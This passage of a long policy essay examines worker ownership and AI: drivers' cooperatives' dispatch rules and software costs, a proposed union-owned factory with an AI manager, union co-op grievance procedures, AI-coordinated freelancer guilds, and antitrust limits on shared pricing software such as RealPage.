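The driver with the lowest score gets the ride. If *k* is zero, the nearest driver always wins. If *k* is 0.2, an outer driver starts to get central rides once a central driver has earned over $50 more, because 0.2 × 50 offsets the outer driver's ten extra minutes of driving. *k* is the number of minutes the cooperative will make a passenger wait to even out a dollar of earnings. An engineer could mistake it for a technical setting and pick a value without noticing that six members would want it high and four would want it at zero.

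Drivers could also refuse long pickups. The membership agreement of Drivers Cooperative-Colorado treats them as independent contractors who are free from control and direction. A rule that equalises earnings in theory may therefore need a driver's consent for each long pickup. Contractor status can also raise questions of price-fixing law when drivers agree on fares together.

### What ownership changed

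The Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Platform Cooperativism and the Political Philosophy of Workplace Technologies* presents worker ownership as the way to make the labour process serve workers' interests. Few studies have examined this. In *Chained to the App*, Schreyer (2024) compared multinational food-delivery companies in Germany with local courier cooperatives. Algorithmic management centralised control at the companies and limited couriers' autonomy, while the cooperatives put more weight on communication, trust and self-determination. But size may explain part of the difference, because couriers at a small local firm can ring the dispatcher.

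Commercial platforms also differ from one another. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, cites ethnographic research on couriers for the delivery app Wolt, who experienced its algorithmic management as less harsh than Uber's. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of a drivers' cooperative's matching rule with a commercial rival's, which would settle the matter.

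The best-documented attempt to change how software affected drivers is the New York cooperative's guarantee of $30 an hour. A driver who signed up for a shift of at least four hours, attempted every trip and reached the first pickup on time would get a top-up if her trips paid less than that. This shifted the risk of a slow day from the driver to the cooperative. But a former data engineer told Khafagy that Limosys, the limousine-dispatch program the cooperative had bought, recorded trips but not the hours drivers spent on the road. Drivers phoned in their hours instead, and staff kept spreadsheets.

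Three drivers told Khafagy they had not been getting $30. The cooperative replied that it had since automated the payments, that the guarantee was "very real", and that it had paid $225,116 in top-ups by November 2023. Over the same period it paid about $9 million for trips, so top-ups added about 2.5% to that. The share may have been small because most shifts already paid close to $30, because few drivers qualified, or because the system missed hours. Members could not tell which without good records of working time.

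Ownership changed more than how the surplus is divided. Drivers also gained a hearing, a pay floor that may not be reliable and, in Colorado, steadier fares and receipts that show the driver's share of each payment. It is much less clear that ownership changed which driver gets the next ride.

### Building the software or renting it

*Why Isn't Uber Worker-Managed?*, an economics paper, starts from the puzzle that platforms with algorithmic management are seldom worker cooperatives, even though they need no elaborate governance and so should be easier to run as cooperatives. New York's experience suggests that one reason is that somebody has to pay for the algorithm and the members have to agree on how much.

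The cooperative spent $600,000 on its platform in 2022. By late 2023, according to a driver's message that Tortorici quotes, engineering and maintenance cost nearly $50,000 a month, about as much as the cooperative had left after paying drivers. The app still lacked tools to verify completed jobs, which let brokers withhold payment. Engineers in New York charged $150 to $200 an hour and drivers made perhaps $20 to $40, so an hour of programming cost as much as a driver earned in several hours. Hansmann would predict this conflict of interests. Members of the technical team resigned in 2022 after accusing the leaders of creating a toxic environment. Forman blamed a class divide and said the professionals had refused to answer to drivers.

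From October 2023 to June 2024, the two sides split completely. The drivers went back to Limosys, while Forman and some engineers kept developing the app through a new company and offered it to cooperatives elsewhere. Tortorici compares the split to a blown head gasket, the failure of the seal between two parts of an engine.

Colorado adopted that app, had trouble with its maps and notifications, and replaced it with software from TADA, a Singaporean ride-hailing company. Westword's *Driver-Owned Ridershare App Relaunches With Improved Service, Same Benefits for Drivers* reports that TADA owns the technology and that riders pay 60 cents a trip towards it. The spring 2026 report that GEO reposted was therefore wrong, or at least imprecise, to call the platform "owned and operated by the drivers themselves". Minsun Ji, who helped set up the cooperative, replies that drivers own the business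 and control everything except app development. That is a large exception, because if drivers voted to change *k*, nothing would happen until TADA agreed to change the code. Cooperatives that rent an AI model depend on their supplier in a similar way.

Renting software is still sensible for a firm with so little money. Forman argued in 2022 that a latecomer can cheaply rent what its rivals spent billions to develop, and the Colorado cooperative got a working app that way. Shared open software might eventually give cooperatives more control. *OpenCourier* (2025) proposes an open protocol for community-owned delivery platforms. *Social.Wiki* (2026) describes a prototype ride app in which a driver accepts a request and the passenger then confirms the driver. The prototype has completed one unpaid ride.

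### Members who seldom drive

A part-time driver who also works through two other apps has little reason to spend an evening on bylaws. The New York cooperative made membership free in 2021, so thousands of people could join without committing much. If even a tenth of its 12,000 recruits had voting rights, they would outnumber the full-time drivers by more than twenty to one. But a handful of regulars could decide the outcome if the part-time drivers didn't vote. Neither cooperative seems to publish its turnout.

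Drivers who did take part in New York had limited power. The driver board met weekly, often for hours, but could only advise on finances. Sixteen of its members signed a letter of no confidence in Forman in May 2023, and one of them later said nothing had happened as a result. Forman stepped down that October. He told Khafagy that any member could inspect the accounts, though a former board member said Forman had refused to show them. He also said a grant now paid driver-board members $30 an hour for meetings, but a serving member said in July 2024 that he had received nothing.

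The Colorado cooperative requires more of drivers when they join. New members pay $100, according to Westword, and must attend an orientation, according to High Country News. These requirements probably produce better-informed voters, but they also leave more drivers outside the membership. Shareable's *Driving change* counts just over 620 members and another 3,000 drivers on the way to becoming owners.

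### Ownership before ethics

Trebor Scholz, who coined the term "platform cooperativism" in 2014, and Stefano Tortorici, who wrote the New York study, draw on cases like these in *Cooperative AI?* to argue that rules on fairness and transparency leave the main question, ownership, untouched. Unless ownership changes too, they write, demands for fairness and transparency reach company boardrooms only as "polite suggestions". They concede that most cooperatives can't afford AI and that successful ones often come to resemble ordinary companies. They therefore favour hybrids in which public institutions, cooperatives and social movements share control.

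The New York case supports half of this argument. Its drivers legally owned the firm and still lost the use of their app for months, so ownership was not enough without money and people to maintain the software. Public money could help maintain it, but would bring another party into the dispute over matching. A transit authority that pays for disabled passengers' rides has good reason to want the nearest driver sent every time, whatever the six drivers on the edge of town have voted for.

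## A union that owns a factory and lets AI manage it

The drivers' cooperatives struggled to pay for an app, and a factory costs far more. Unions have at least indirect access to that much money through their members' pension funds. The Approximate Mind's *The Owned Factory*, one of a series of online essays about AI, proposes that a union use pension capital to buy a closed plant, hand its management to AI and make its workers the owners. No union is known to have done all of this, though unions have tried several parts separately.

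### The plant near Lordstown

The essay describes an imaginary catalytic-converter plant near Lordstown, Ohio, that employed 340 people at its peak and closed in 2019. The AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, or one of its member unions buys the empty building cheaply. An AI manager replaces everyone from the floor supervisor to the regional vice-president, and handles production scheduling, supply, quality systems, finance, regulatory compliance and the search for customers. Fifty-three workers make the product and own the firm through the union, a cooperative or some other legal form. They keep what remains after operating costs, loan repayments and reinvestment. One of them is Charlene, a quality inspector who can hear a bad weld. After the plant closed, she took a warehouse job that paid $14 an hour less.

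The essay is inconsistent about who decides what the plant makes. At first the AI manager picks the product by comparing market demand with the plant's abilities and supplies. Later the essay lists the product among the strategic questions that workers must settle themselves, along with prices, the surplus and whether to expand. This matters because the product determines which skills the plant needs, and therefore which of the 53 have a job. Members would be wise to reserve the decision for themselves.

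Better-known versions of the idea don't involve owning a factory. A 2026 essay in The New Republic argues that displaced workers should own the capital that replaces them, through employee shares, public stakes in AI models or a sovereign fund that pays dividends. It also argues that programmers and paralegals are unlikely to organise to demand this, because AI removes their jobs before they see themselves as a group. Steelworkers shared a trade and a mill, and Charlene and her old crew have something similar, which makes a closed factory an easier place to start than most offices.

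### Testing the conditions

The Approximate Mind sets four conditions: AI that can manage manufacturing without human managers, workers willing to govern together, a product that sells, and financing. It describes each as plausible but not certain.

According to the paper, AI is the part of this plan closest to ready, because it already handles scheduling, quality, supply, finance and compliance at least as well as a typical plant manager. The paper cites no trial of this. Even if AI does each of these jobs that well, a manager also has to trade them off against one another, for example when a late delivery forces a choice between missing a customer's deadline and skipping an inspection. The nearest real test, the AI-managed shop Andon Market, is a much simpler business than a factory.

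The essay is more cautious about self-government. Its workers are used to taking orders, and they want different things. Charlene has debts and wants higher wages now, while a 27-year-old colleague wants new equipment that would pay off in three years. Another member wants the cooperative to hire her cousin. AI replaces the managers who used to settle such disputes but doesn't end the disputes, much as Hansmann's theory suggests. The essay may underrate the workers' ability to govern themselves, though, because people who have belonged to a union have often elected officers, voted on contracts and sat through long meetings.

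Past experience with employee shares is less encouraging. Witherell, Cooper and Peck (2012), in *Sustainable Jobs, Sustainable Communities*, recall that in the late 1980s and early 1990s some American unions accepted contract concessions in return for shares in struggling companies. Often little changed on the shop floor, and many workers came to see ownership as another way to squeeze them. The few conversions that did fairly well gave employees a majority stake and changed how the company worked. An AI manager would change how a company works, but could do so without giving workers more say.

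The plant also has to sell what it makes, and removing the managers is only a limited help. Suppose a firm of this size would otherwise employ six managers at a total cost of $120,000 each. Removing them would save $720,000 a year, or about $6.50 an hour for each of the 53 workers. That is less than half of Charlene's $14, before the firm has paid for the AI or repaid any of the loan. Even according to the essay, foreign rivals' main advantage is cheap labour, not lean management.

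A union has bought a company before, though the essay suggests this would be new. *Are Union Co-op Labor Negotiations a Win-Win and for Whom?* (Levinson, 2025) describes Rath Packing, an Iowa meatpacker that a local of the food workers' union rescued through an employee stock ownership plan, a trust that holds shares for the staff. Workers held most of the seats on the trust's board, and workers and union nominees made up the company's board. Rath did well at first, then went bankrupt and liquidated its assets in 1985. The essay argues that even if the Lordstown cooperative failed in its third year, it would have proved that managers are optional. But a firm can last two years on borrowed money, so it would be unclear whether the AI had managed well.

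### Whose pension money?

The pension fund for a union's members is a separate trust that holds money for workers and retirees, and the union does not own it. Where many employers pay into one fund, unions and employers normally appoint equal numbers of trustees. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 requires trustees to act solely in the interest of the people who will draw the pensions, to invest with the care of a prudent person who knows the field, and to diversify the fund's investments.

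The trustees could easily meet their duty to diversify, since a $10 million investment would be 0.1% of a $10 billion fund. Their duty of prudence would be harder to meet, because they would have to show that an untested kind of firm offered a return that justified the risk. They may generally favour an investment for creating union jobs only if it is financially as good as the alternatives, since reopening a plant does not in itself benefit a retired electrician in another state.

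The act also restricts self-dealing. Unless an exemption applies, a pension plan may not lend to the union whose members it covers, to a company the union half owns, or to an employer whose workers are in the plan. The Lordstown plant might therefore have to borrow from one fund and enrol its workers in another.

Pension funds have financed unionised firms before, on terms that should worry prospective owners. Coffin (1966), in *National Labor Relations Board et al., Petitioners, v. David Buttrick Company, Respondent*, a federal appeals court opinion, describes a $4 million loan that a Teamsters pension fund made in 1963 to Whiting Milk, a Boston-area dairy company. The fund took mortgages on the company's property, a pledge of all its stock and open-ended resignations from its main officers and directors. If Whiting defaulted on any obligation, the fund could run the business. If a cooperative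 borrowed on such terms, its members would have the final say only while they kept up the payments.

Witherell and colleagues suggest gentler arrangements. Several outside investors could each hold 10% to 20%, and members would buy them out over time. Alternatively, the cooperative could stay wholly in its members' hands and form a joint company with the investors. An investor might also ask for a "golden share", which carries a veto over decisions such as selling the business. This veto should expire on a fixed date. Levinson (2018) adds in *Union Co-ops and the Revival of Labor Law* that unions could apply for funding under a 1978 law on cooperation between labour and management.

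### When the union is the employer

A union that buys a factory may lose its right to represent workers at other factories. In 1954 the National Labor Relations Board, which supervises union elections and bargaining at private American companies, ruled that the lens maker Bausch & Lomb did not have to bargain with a local union that owned a competing optical business in the same city. Unions usually moderate their demands because their members need the company to survive, but this union could profit if Bausch & Lomb failed. Although nobody had shown that the union had abused its position, the board did not require proof, because the union had the opportunity and "the temptation is too great."

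If the autoworkers' union owned the Lordstown plant, any other maker of catalytic converters could try this argument against the union. The union might gain 53 jobs but lose the right to bargain for thousands of people.

Later rulings have made the argument harder to win. *Qualification of Representative*, a chapter of the board's guide to its own decisions, explains that the danger must be "clear and present". A plan to start a competing business is not enough. The board also saw no conflict when a union ran a cooperative store only for its members, or when strikers published a newspaper that would close when the strike ended.

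The question of pension loans took longer to settle. Buttrick, a dairy, refused to bargain with a Teamsters local because the fund had lent money to its competitor, Whiting. The board dismissed the objection because the local was not affiliated with the fund and had not helped to arrange the loan. Coffin called these "correct answers to the wrong questions". The Teamsters' president could block a local's strike and, through bodies he controlled, its contracts, and he also had a duty to protect the fund's money. The court told the board to consider what someone in that position might be tempted to do. The board reconsidered and still let the local represent Buttrick's drivers. The court agreed in 1968, and *National Labor Relations Board v. David Buttrick Company* puts a "considerable burden" on an employer who alleges a conflict.

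In a more recent case, taxi drivers in Denver organised with the Communications Workers of America (CWA) in 2006 and formed a cooperative called Union Taxi, according to CWA's *Denver SuperShuttle Drivers Organizing for Dignity*. When the same union local tried to represent drivers at SuperShuttle, an airport van company, a regional official disqualified it because of its ties to Union Taxi. The National Labor Relations Board reversed that decision because unions commonly represent workers at competing firms and SuperShuttle had not shown that the local's ties to Union Taxi threatened bargaining at SuperShuttle (NLRB, 2011). SuperShuttle's drivers then voted 77 to 4 for the union, CWA reports.

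Union Taxi was a drivers' cooperative, but in the Bausch & Lomb case the union itself owned the business. A union that helped the Lordstown workers buy their plant would therefore be in a much stronger position than one that bought it for itself.

According to *Qualification of Representative*, a union cannot bargain for its own employees. It also cannot represent the staff of another union if both belong to the same parent, because it would in effect be bargaining with itself. If the union owned the plant, Charlene and her colleagues would probably need a different union or go without one. If the workers owned the plant instead, that obstacle would disappear, but American law does not clearly settle how far people who control a firm count as employees with a right to bargain.

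### A bargaining committee inside the firm

The United Steelworkers developed a version in which the workers own the firm and the union only represents them. The union signed an agreement with Mondragon, the Basque group of cooperatives, in 2009 and published a template for "union co-ops" in 2012. Witherell and colleagues, who wrote the template, came from the union, Mondragon's American arm and an employee-ownership centre in Ohio.

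As in a normal large worker cooperative, every worker-owner has an equal share and one vote in a general assembly, which meets annually and elects the board of directors. The board appoints the managers. Mondragon's cooperatives often add a social council, which represents members as workers but can only advise. The template replaces the council with a union committee, elected by the areas of the firm, that bargains with the managers over pay, benefits and conditions. Nobody may sit on more than one of the board, the management team and the union committee at the same time.

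Owners have at least two reasons to bargain with managers whom their own board appointed. An annual vote gives workers little control over what a manager does between votes, and a majority can treat a minority badly. If 30 of Lordstown's 53 members were assemblers and 23 were welders, the assemblers could vote to cut the welders' pay. A collective agreement fixes the rate for each job, usually for several years, and it overrides the bylaws on pay and conditions. The managers cannot change it without the committee's consent.

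The template requires every manager to be a worker-owner, so to use an AI manager the cooperative would have to change that rule or appoint a member to answer for the AI. Dismissing an AI manager could also be slow. The board may remove a manager at any time, but if it will not act, two-thirds of the members (36 people at Lordstown) must petition for a special assembly. The assembly must take place within 30 days, and two-thirds of those present must vote for removal. An AI manager could place many bad orders in 30 days, so the members would also want somebody to have the power to suspend it immediately.

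The model's results so far are modest and do not show that it can support a large manufacturer. Schlachter (2017) counted at least eleven American initiatives trying to use it. *Stronger Together?*, Schlachter's study of the first of them, in Cincinnati, describes six possibilities and dilemmas of union involvement but does not settle the debate. Levinson names about twenty unionised cooperatives in trades such as home care, printing, taxis and coffee, though not all of them are based on the model. Of these, New Era Windows in Chicago is the most like Lordstown. Workers founded it after the window factory that employed them closed.

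The clearest achievement is in bargaining. Levinson reviewed nine agreements and interviewed people who had negotiated them. The cooperatives generally opened their books to the union, which American employers rarely have to do, and the talks tended to be quick. One union lawyer called his talks the quickest and easiest of hundreds. But these are participants' impressions, and easy talks can also mean that nobody pressed the workers' case. At Saturn, a General Motors company that the autoworkers' union helped run, workers voted out their first local union officers after a few years because the officers seemed too close to management.

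The agreements contain little about AI. At Snow River, a manufacturing cooperative, the board reserves the right to introduce new methods. A nurses' cooperative in California promised to consult the union before making certain changes, including switching app suppliers. None of the nine agreements covers how to share the gains as machines take over more of the work. Kevin O'Brien, the general manager of Worx Printing, told Levinson that automation was "a dribble of water that is about to become a tidal wave". Negotiators at Worx concluded that workers would benefit from automation only if they owned the company, including its robots.

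### Who hears Charlene's complaint?

Suppose the AI manager at Lordstown traces a batch of faulty converters to Charlene's station and suspends her without pay, but she thinks a new sensor is to blame. In an ordinary unionised plant, she would complain to her supervisor. The union would then take the case to more senior managers and, if that failed, to an outside arbitrator. If AI has replaced all the managers, the same system that suspended her would review her complaint at every step before the arbitrator.

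Her share in the firm gives her little protection because it carries only one vote in 53. If she won $5,300 in back pay, each of her colleagues would in effect pay $100 of it. Some of them may also have voted for the inspection rule that the AI manager applied. An assembly of members would therefore be a poor judge of her case, and so, to a lesser degree, would a jury of colleagues like the one the New York drivers set up.

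Witherell and colleagues provide for an impartial arbitrator as the last resort. This should work just as well under an AI manager, since the ruling binds the cooperative. The earlier steps need a person. The simplest solution is to make discipline a reserved decision, so that the AI manager may report the faulty batch and recommend a penalty, but only a named member can suspend anybody. The union committee would also need the sensor data, the AI manager's instructions and a record of which model was running that day. The committee should be able to get these without asking the AI manager, which might select and summarise the evidence against its own decision.

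Our Harvest, an urban farm cooperative in Cincinnati, agreed on a different procedure, which Levinson calls binding mediation. A neutral person first tries to settle the dispute and, if that fails, decides it. The decision draws on things the parties said during mediation that an arbitrator might never have heard. This probably suits disputes between people who must keep working together. It seems less suited to Charlene's case, which depends on whether a sensor works. The same fault may have affected other inspectors, who would gain more from a reasoned public ruling than from a private settlement.

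The union committee should not choose the AI manager or its supplier, because it would then have a reason to defend them. Cooperative Home Care Associates, a New York firm that Levinson identifies as the oldest union cooperative still operating in the United States, has a similar rule that worker-owners may vote on company business as owners but not as union officers. At Lordstown, the board would choose and supervise the AI manager, and the committee would be free to argue that the board had chosen badly.

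### Bargaining over AI without buying the company

Most unions will try to influence AI at companies they do not own. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for more than four months in 2023, and the terms they won included guarantees that people, not generative AI, would write scripts. Video-game performers ended a strike in 2025 with a contract that requires companies to get their consent before using AI replicas of them, and lets them suspend that consent for new material during future strikes.

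Such agreements need no capital and put nobody's pension at risk. But American employers have to bargain over management decisions only where those decisions affect terms and conditions of employment, and union contracts covered only 6.8% of private-sector workers in 2025. A strike also threatens an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. If AI does more of the work each year, a union may be able to win more now than later, which is the best reason to seek some ownership early.

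In Europe, some experts want the law to give workers a veto over AI systems that affect their work. *Towards a Right to Shape AI*, by the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, summarises proposals from a report that the Spanish government commissioned. Under these proposals, works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff inside a firm, could approve or block such systems. In the largest multinational companies, an AI system would need a majority on the company's board and another on its European works council. The company would have to pay for two expert advisers, one of them on AI. European works councils currently have rights only to information and consultation. Workers could use a veto to stop a bad system, but shareholders would still get the profit from the systems that workers approved unless the workers bargained for part of it.

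A proposed "Union of Humans" would bargain with AI companies over training data instead of jobs. The argument is that models need fresh human writing and developers may run out of good public text between 2026 and 2032, so millions of people could win concessions by withholding new writing. The companies would put part of their revenue into a global fund that would pay everyone a dividend, much as Alaska shares its oil income with its residents.

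This too is only a proposal, and its leverage is doubtful. AI companies already have the text they collected, and they increasingly train models on material that other models generate or on tasks that software can check. Anyone who kept writing during a data strike would weaken it and still receive the dividend. American labour law would not help much either, because a labour organisation must have employees as participants and exist at least partly to deal with employers. The people whom AI companies employ to rate and correct their models' answers could form one. Someone who posts recipes online is not an AI company's employee, so the company could decline to meet her.

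## A guild of independent workers with an AI coordinator

A freelance designer has no employer to bargain with and may not want to share a business with other designers, but she can join a guild and stay in business for herself. Recent proposals would give much of a guild's work to AI. No guild is known to have an AI coordinator that does all of this work, but investor-owned marketplaces for freelancers already use AI for some of it.

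### Why firms exist

The economic argument for such guilds starts from a puzzle that the economist Ronald Coase noticed as a student: if prices coordinate the economy, why do so many people spend their working days following orders? In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) answered that using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out the going price, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Employment replaces these contracts with a single one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) added the costs of inspecting work and settling disputes.

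Giving orders has costs too, so a firm grows only until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying the same thing on the market or having another firm organise it.

Suppose a publisher needs 40 book covers a year. Finding a freelancer, agreeing a fee and checking the result costs €300 in staff time per cover, or €12,000 a year. Supervising a designer on the payroll would cost €8,000 a year. If the design work itself costs the same either way, the publisher will employ a designer. If AI cut the cost of dealing with freelancers to €100 per cover, or €4,000 a year, the publisher should buy from freelancers instead. But if AI also cut the cost of supervision to €2,000, the publisher should still employ a designer.

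Coase made this point about the telephone in a footnote, saying that it would shrink firms only if it reduced the cost of using the market by more than it reduced the cost of organising. Economists now disagree about AI for the same reason. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate, and write and monitor contracts very cheaply. They expect large shifts in what firms make and what they buy. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, predict that small specialists will gain ground where knowledge changes quickly, provided that the cost of checking a job grows more slowly than the number of suppliers working on it. They concede that AI also makes large firms easier to run, and they have a stake as founders of a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests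 that AI might instead favour giant firms, for a different reason from the one in Imas, Koh and Legg's model. A firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all its others, so its costs may keep falling as it grows.

Even if freelancers outcompete firms, Coase's argument does not show that they need a guild, because an investor-owned marketplace could also match them with clients. A guild has to offer what that marketplace supplies badly, such as training, a reputation for workers clients don't know, and protection against a bad year.

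### From income insurance to AI assessment

In the 1990s, two MIT researchers revived the idea of the guild, mainly as a way to protect workers. In *Flexible Work Arrangements and 21st Century Worker's Guilds*, Laubacher and Malone (1997) imagined independent organisations that would give workers a stable "home" as they moved from job to job. In the newspaper article *Rebirth of the guild*, Malone and Laubacher (2000) proposed that members pay in part of their income in good times and receive a guaranteed minimum in bad times. Their model was the Screen Actors Guild, whose benefits fund received up to 30% of a member's base pay.

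They thought a guild could do this better than the state because its members would have a reason to help an idle colleague find work, and to press one who wasn't trying. But the scheme is weak when many members lose work at once, as people in the same trade tend to do in a recession or when software can do their jobs. If nine working designers each paid in €200 a month, they could guarantee €1,800 to a tenth. If four of the ten lost their work together, the other six could give only €300 to each of the four.

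In versions from the past two years, AI does more of the work. *Rigid work models won't survive AI. Here's what will* (Monahan and Levit, 2025) proposes "skills-driven guilds" in which members prove their ability through past projects, peer reviews and AI-driven assessments, and businesses match with them instantly. Either the freelancers or large companies would pay for the guild, and the companies would get preferred access to its best people. A guild funded by its members' customers would be unlikely to press those customers for better terms. Monahan ran the research institute of Upwork, a freelance marketplace that the article presents as an early form of such a guild.

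*The Guild Model (AI Economy)*, an entry in the online encyclopedia You On AI Field Guide, proposes that guilds certify how well members direct AI tools and catch the tools' mistakes. It warns that a guild without open admission and outside scrutiny becomes a cartel. *Worker-Owned Cooperative Models for Training Artificial Intelligence* proposes letting online workers earn ownership of the AI systems they train. Workers surveyed on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were willing to give up 25% of their earnings for such a stake. A guild's AI coordinator would also learn from its members' work, so the members would have a similar claim to owning it.

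### What freelancers' organisations use software for

Smart, a Belgian organisation that began by serving artists and became a cooperative in 2016, is a working example without an AI manager. A member finds her own client, agrees a fee and enters the job in Smart's online system. Smart then invoices the client and employs her for the length of the job. It pays her on time even if the client is late, from a fund to which all members contribute a small percentage of each invoice. The software handles contracts, invoices and social-security paperwork, but the member decides what to charge and whom to work for.

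Braintrust, an American talent network, matches freelancers with companies. Fortune (2020) described it as an attempt to build a giant online workers' cooperative. Its co-founder said the network saved companies such as Porsche most of the 50% fee that an agency would charge. Companies paid freelancers in cash, while blockchain tokens gave their holders votes. Fortune questioned how many freelancers would bother with the tokens. People can also buy tokens without doing any work, and venture funds bought a large batch in 2021, so "worker-owned" is at best a loose description.

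AI has gone further in organisations that freelancers don't own. Upwork turned its assistant, Uma, into an "AI work agent" in July 2025. Uma interviews candidates, reviews their proposals and summarises the results for clients, according to Eurofound (2025), the European Union's agency for research on working conditions. It also helps freelancers draft proposals, so it may review text that it helped to write. MediaPost's *AI Platform Collective OS Teams Companies With Agency Skill Sets* describes a network that vets independent agencies and then matches them by algorithm. An AI coordinator for a guild would thus mostly combine existing tools in a new way, though ownership by the workers would be unusual.

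### What the coordinator would control

The old guilds did most of the same jobs, and historians disagree sharply about how well. In *The European Guilds* (2019), Sheilagh Ogilvie argues that they mainly enriched their members by keeping out competitors, and that they lasted for centuries because rulers took a share of the gains. S. R. Epstein argued in 1998 that craft guilds lasted because they made training possible. A master who taught an apprentice for years would lose out if the apprentice left as soon as he became useful, so guilds made both sides keep to their agreement. Epstein also doubted that most guilds had the power to enforce the monopolies in their rulebooks.

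Even if Epstein's doubt was justified for medieval guilds, the abuses Ogilvie describes would be easier to commit in a guild run by software. A medieval guild had to send inspectors round the workshops, and a master could secretly sell outside the guild. An AI coordinator that handles every job can apply a rule to every member at almost no cost.

Control over admission gives the coordinator power over who may compete. Many historical guilds shut out women, Jews and migrants, and charged outsiders more to join than masters' sons. An AI coordinator could make a guild exclusive without a vote. If the members told it to keep average earnings above €3,000 a month, the simplest method would be to reject applicants whenever work was scarce. Members could prevent this by requiring it to admit everyone who meets a published standard. Malone and Laubacher proposed having several guilds compete for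 the same workers, so that a rejected designer could apply elsewhere. This would help less if all the guilds rented the same AI system.

Certification means deciding what counts as good work. Ogilvie argues that guilds often demanded longer apprenticeships than the craft required and still let shoddy goods through. AI could at least test people cheaply and often. Shahidi and colleagues cite a study in which job seekers did better when AI interviewed them than when people did, but the jobs were in customer service, where the interviewer does not have to judge a portfolio. A model that learns from members' past work may also give a low score to a designer whose work looks like nobody else's. Guilds also resisted new things, and in many German towns they fought the ribbon loom, which let one weaver make many ribbons at once. A panel of members, including some recent arrivals, should therefore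 hear appeals. The guild would also need to check its certificates, since a client who relied on a carelessly issued one might claim against the guild as well as the designer.

Training is the most useful practice a modern guild could copy from Epstein's account. A senior designer who spends 50 hours teaching a newcomer may be training a future competitor. The coordinator could record those hours and pay her a small share of the newcomer's fees for two years, which would be hard to administer by hand.

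Who earns depends on how jobs are matched to members. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes a matching algorithm that uses the tasks, the workers, their skills and any constraints to find the assignment with the highest total value. The skill scores may themselves be an AI's predictions. Without further constraints, this method would send most of the good jobs to members who already have high scores, and newcomers would get few chances to raise theirs. Historical guilds favoured established masters more crudely, by limiting how many journeymen or looms a rival could use. To give newcomers more chances, a guild could reserve, say, one job in ten for members in their first year. Choosing a matching rule is like choosing a dispatch rule in a drivers' cooperative, except that the guild's members run separate businesses.

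Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen also report experiments on dividing a budget among AI agents. The AI could estimate what each task needed but was worse at finding the best division, so combining its estimates with a conventional algorithm worked better. If this carries over to people, a guild should let AI estimate who suits a job and leave the assignment to an algorithm with a rule that members can read.

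Settling disputes gives the coordinator power over members' reputations. Guild officers used to judge disputes in which their colleagues had an interest. An AI coordinator has no personal ties to the trade, but it might learn to favor a client who brings the guild 30 jobs a year over a member who does four. Like the AI manager at Lordstown, it could also end up judging its own work, so an outside arbitrator should make the final ruling here too.

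### When one system recommends everyone's price

Pricing is the most dangerous of these jobs because an agreement between competitors on what to charge is usually illegal. American courts condemn such agreements without asking whether the price was reasonable. Guild members compete with each other, so this applies to them, and in principle it makes no difference if software calculated the price.

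The leading American case concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the Justice Department alleges that two RealPage products drew on rival landlords' confidential data, such as signed leases and occupancy forecasts, and contained rules, called guardrails, that tended to push rents above competitive levels. According to the department, the landlords broke the law by agreeing to share the data and also by agreeing to use software designed to align their prices, even without agreeing on any particular rent.

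RealPage settled with the government in November 2025. With narrow exceptions, its software may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. It also may not stop landlords from overriding a recommendation. RealPage paid no damages under this deal and admitted no wrongdoing (Rico, 2025, Associated Press). A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

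*Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a court in Tennessee has approved nearly $360 million in settlements for renters. That court did not decide who was right either. Several states maintain that their own claims survive the federal deal, and a judge in Washington, D.C., has cancelled the March 2027 trial date for the city's suit, as Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports. The settlements show what the government objects to, but they do not establish what is illegal. A guild also cannot assume that following their terms would make its own conduct legal, since the Justice Department says that limits on private data depend on the facts of each industry.

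A guild may be easier to prosecute than the landlords were. Each landlord signed its own contract with RealPage, so the government had to argue that the contracts amounted to a common scheme. Guild members would own the pricing system together, and if they voted to adopt it, the minutes would be evidence of an agreement. The US District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026), which the landlord Greystar accepted, forbids Greystar to agree with other landlords, even tacitly, to use a particular pricing product.

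### Who may bargain together

Employees, unlike Greystar, can legally fix prices together. A union fixes the price of its members' labour when it negotiates one wage for all of them, but American statutes of 1914 and 1932 exempt this from competition law. Courts have traditionally denied the exemption to independent contractors. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers were in private practice, so their boycott counted as price-fixing.

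The rule has softened a little. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that jockeys in Puerto Rico could strike over their pay although they were contractors, because the dispute was about the price of their labour. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a similar view in January 2025, over the objections of its two Republican members, one of whom became its chairman days later. That policy does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. Designers who own their equipment and sell finished work to dozens of clients would also find that argument harder to make than jockeys did, because jockeys sell little besides their labour.

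The European Union gives some self-employed people more freedom to bargain collectively. The European Commission's September 2022 guidelines, which still apply, cover people who work alone and rely mainly on their own labour. They may negotiate collectively if they get at least half of their work income from one client, work side by side with their client's employees, or work through a digital labour platform. The Commission also says it will not act against others who bargain collectively with a much stronger client, meaning one with at least ten staff or a turnover above €2 million.

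These rules protect negotiations with a client or platform over working conditions, including pay, but they do not let freelancers decide among themselves what to charge the public. If a guild with an AI coordinator organised members' work closely enough to count as a digital labour platform, the members could bargain collectively with their own guild but still could not use it to fix their fees.

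### Ten designers

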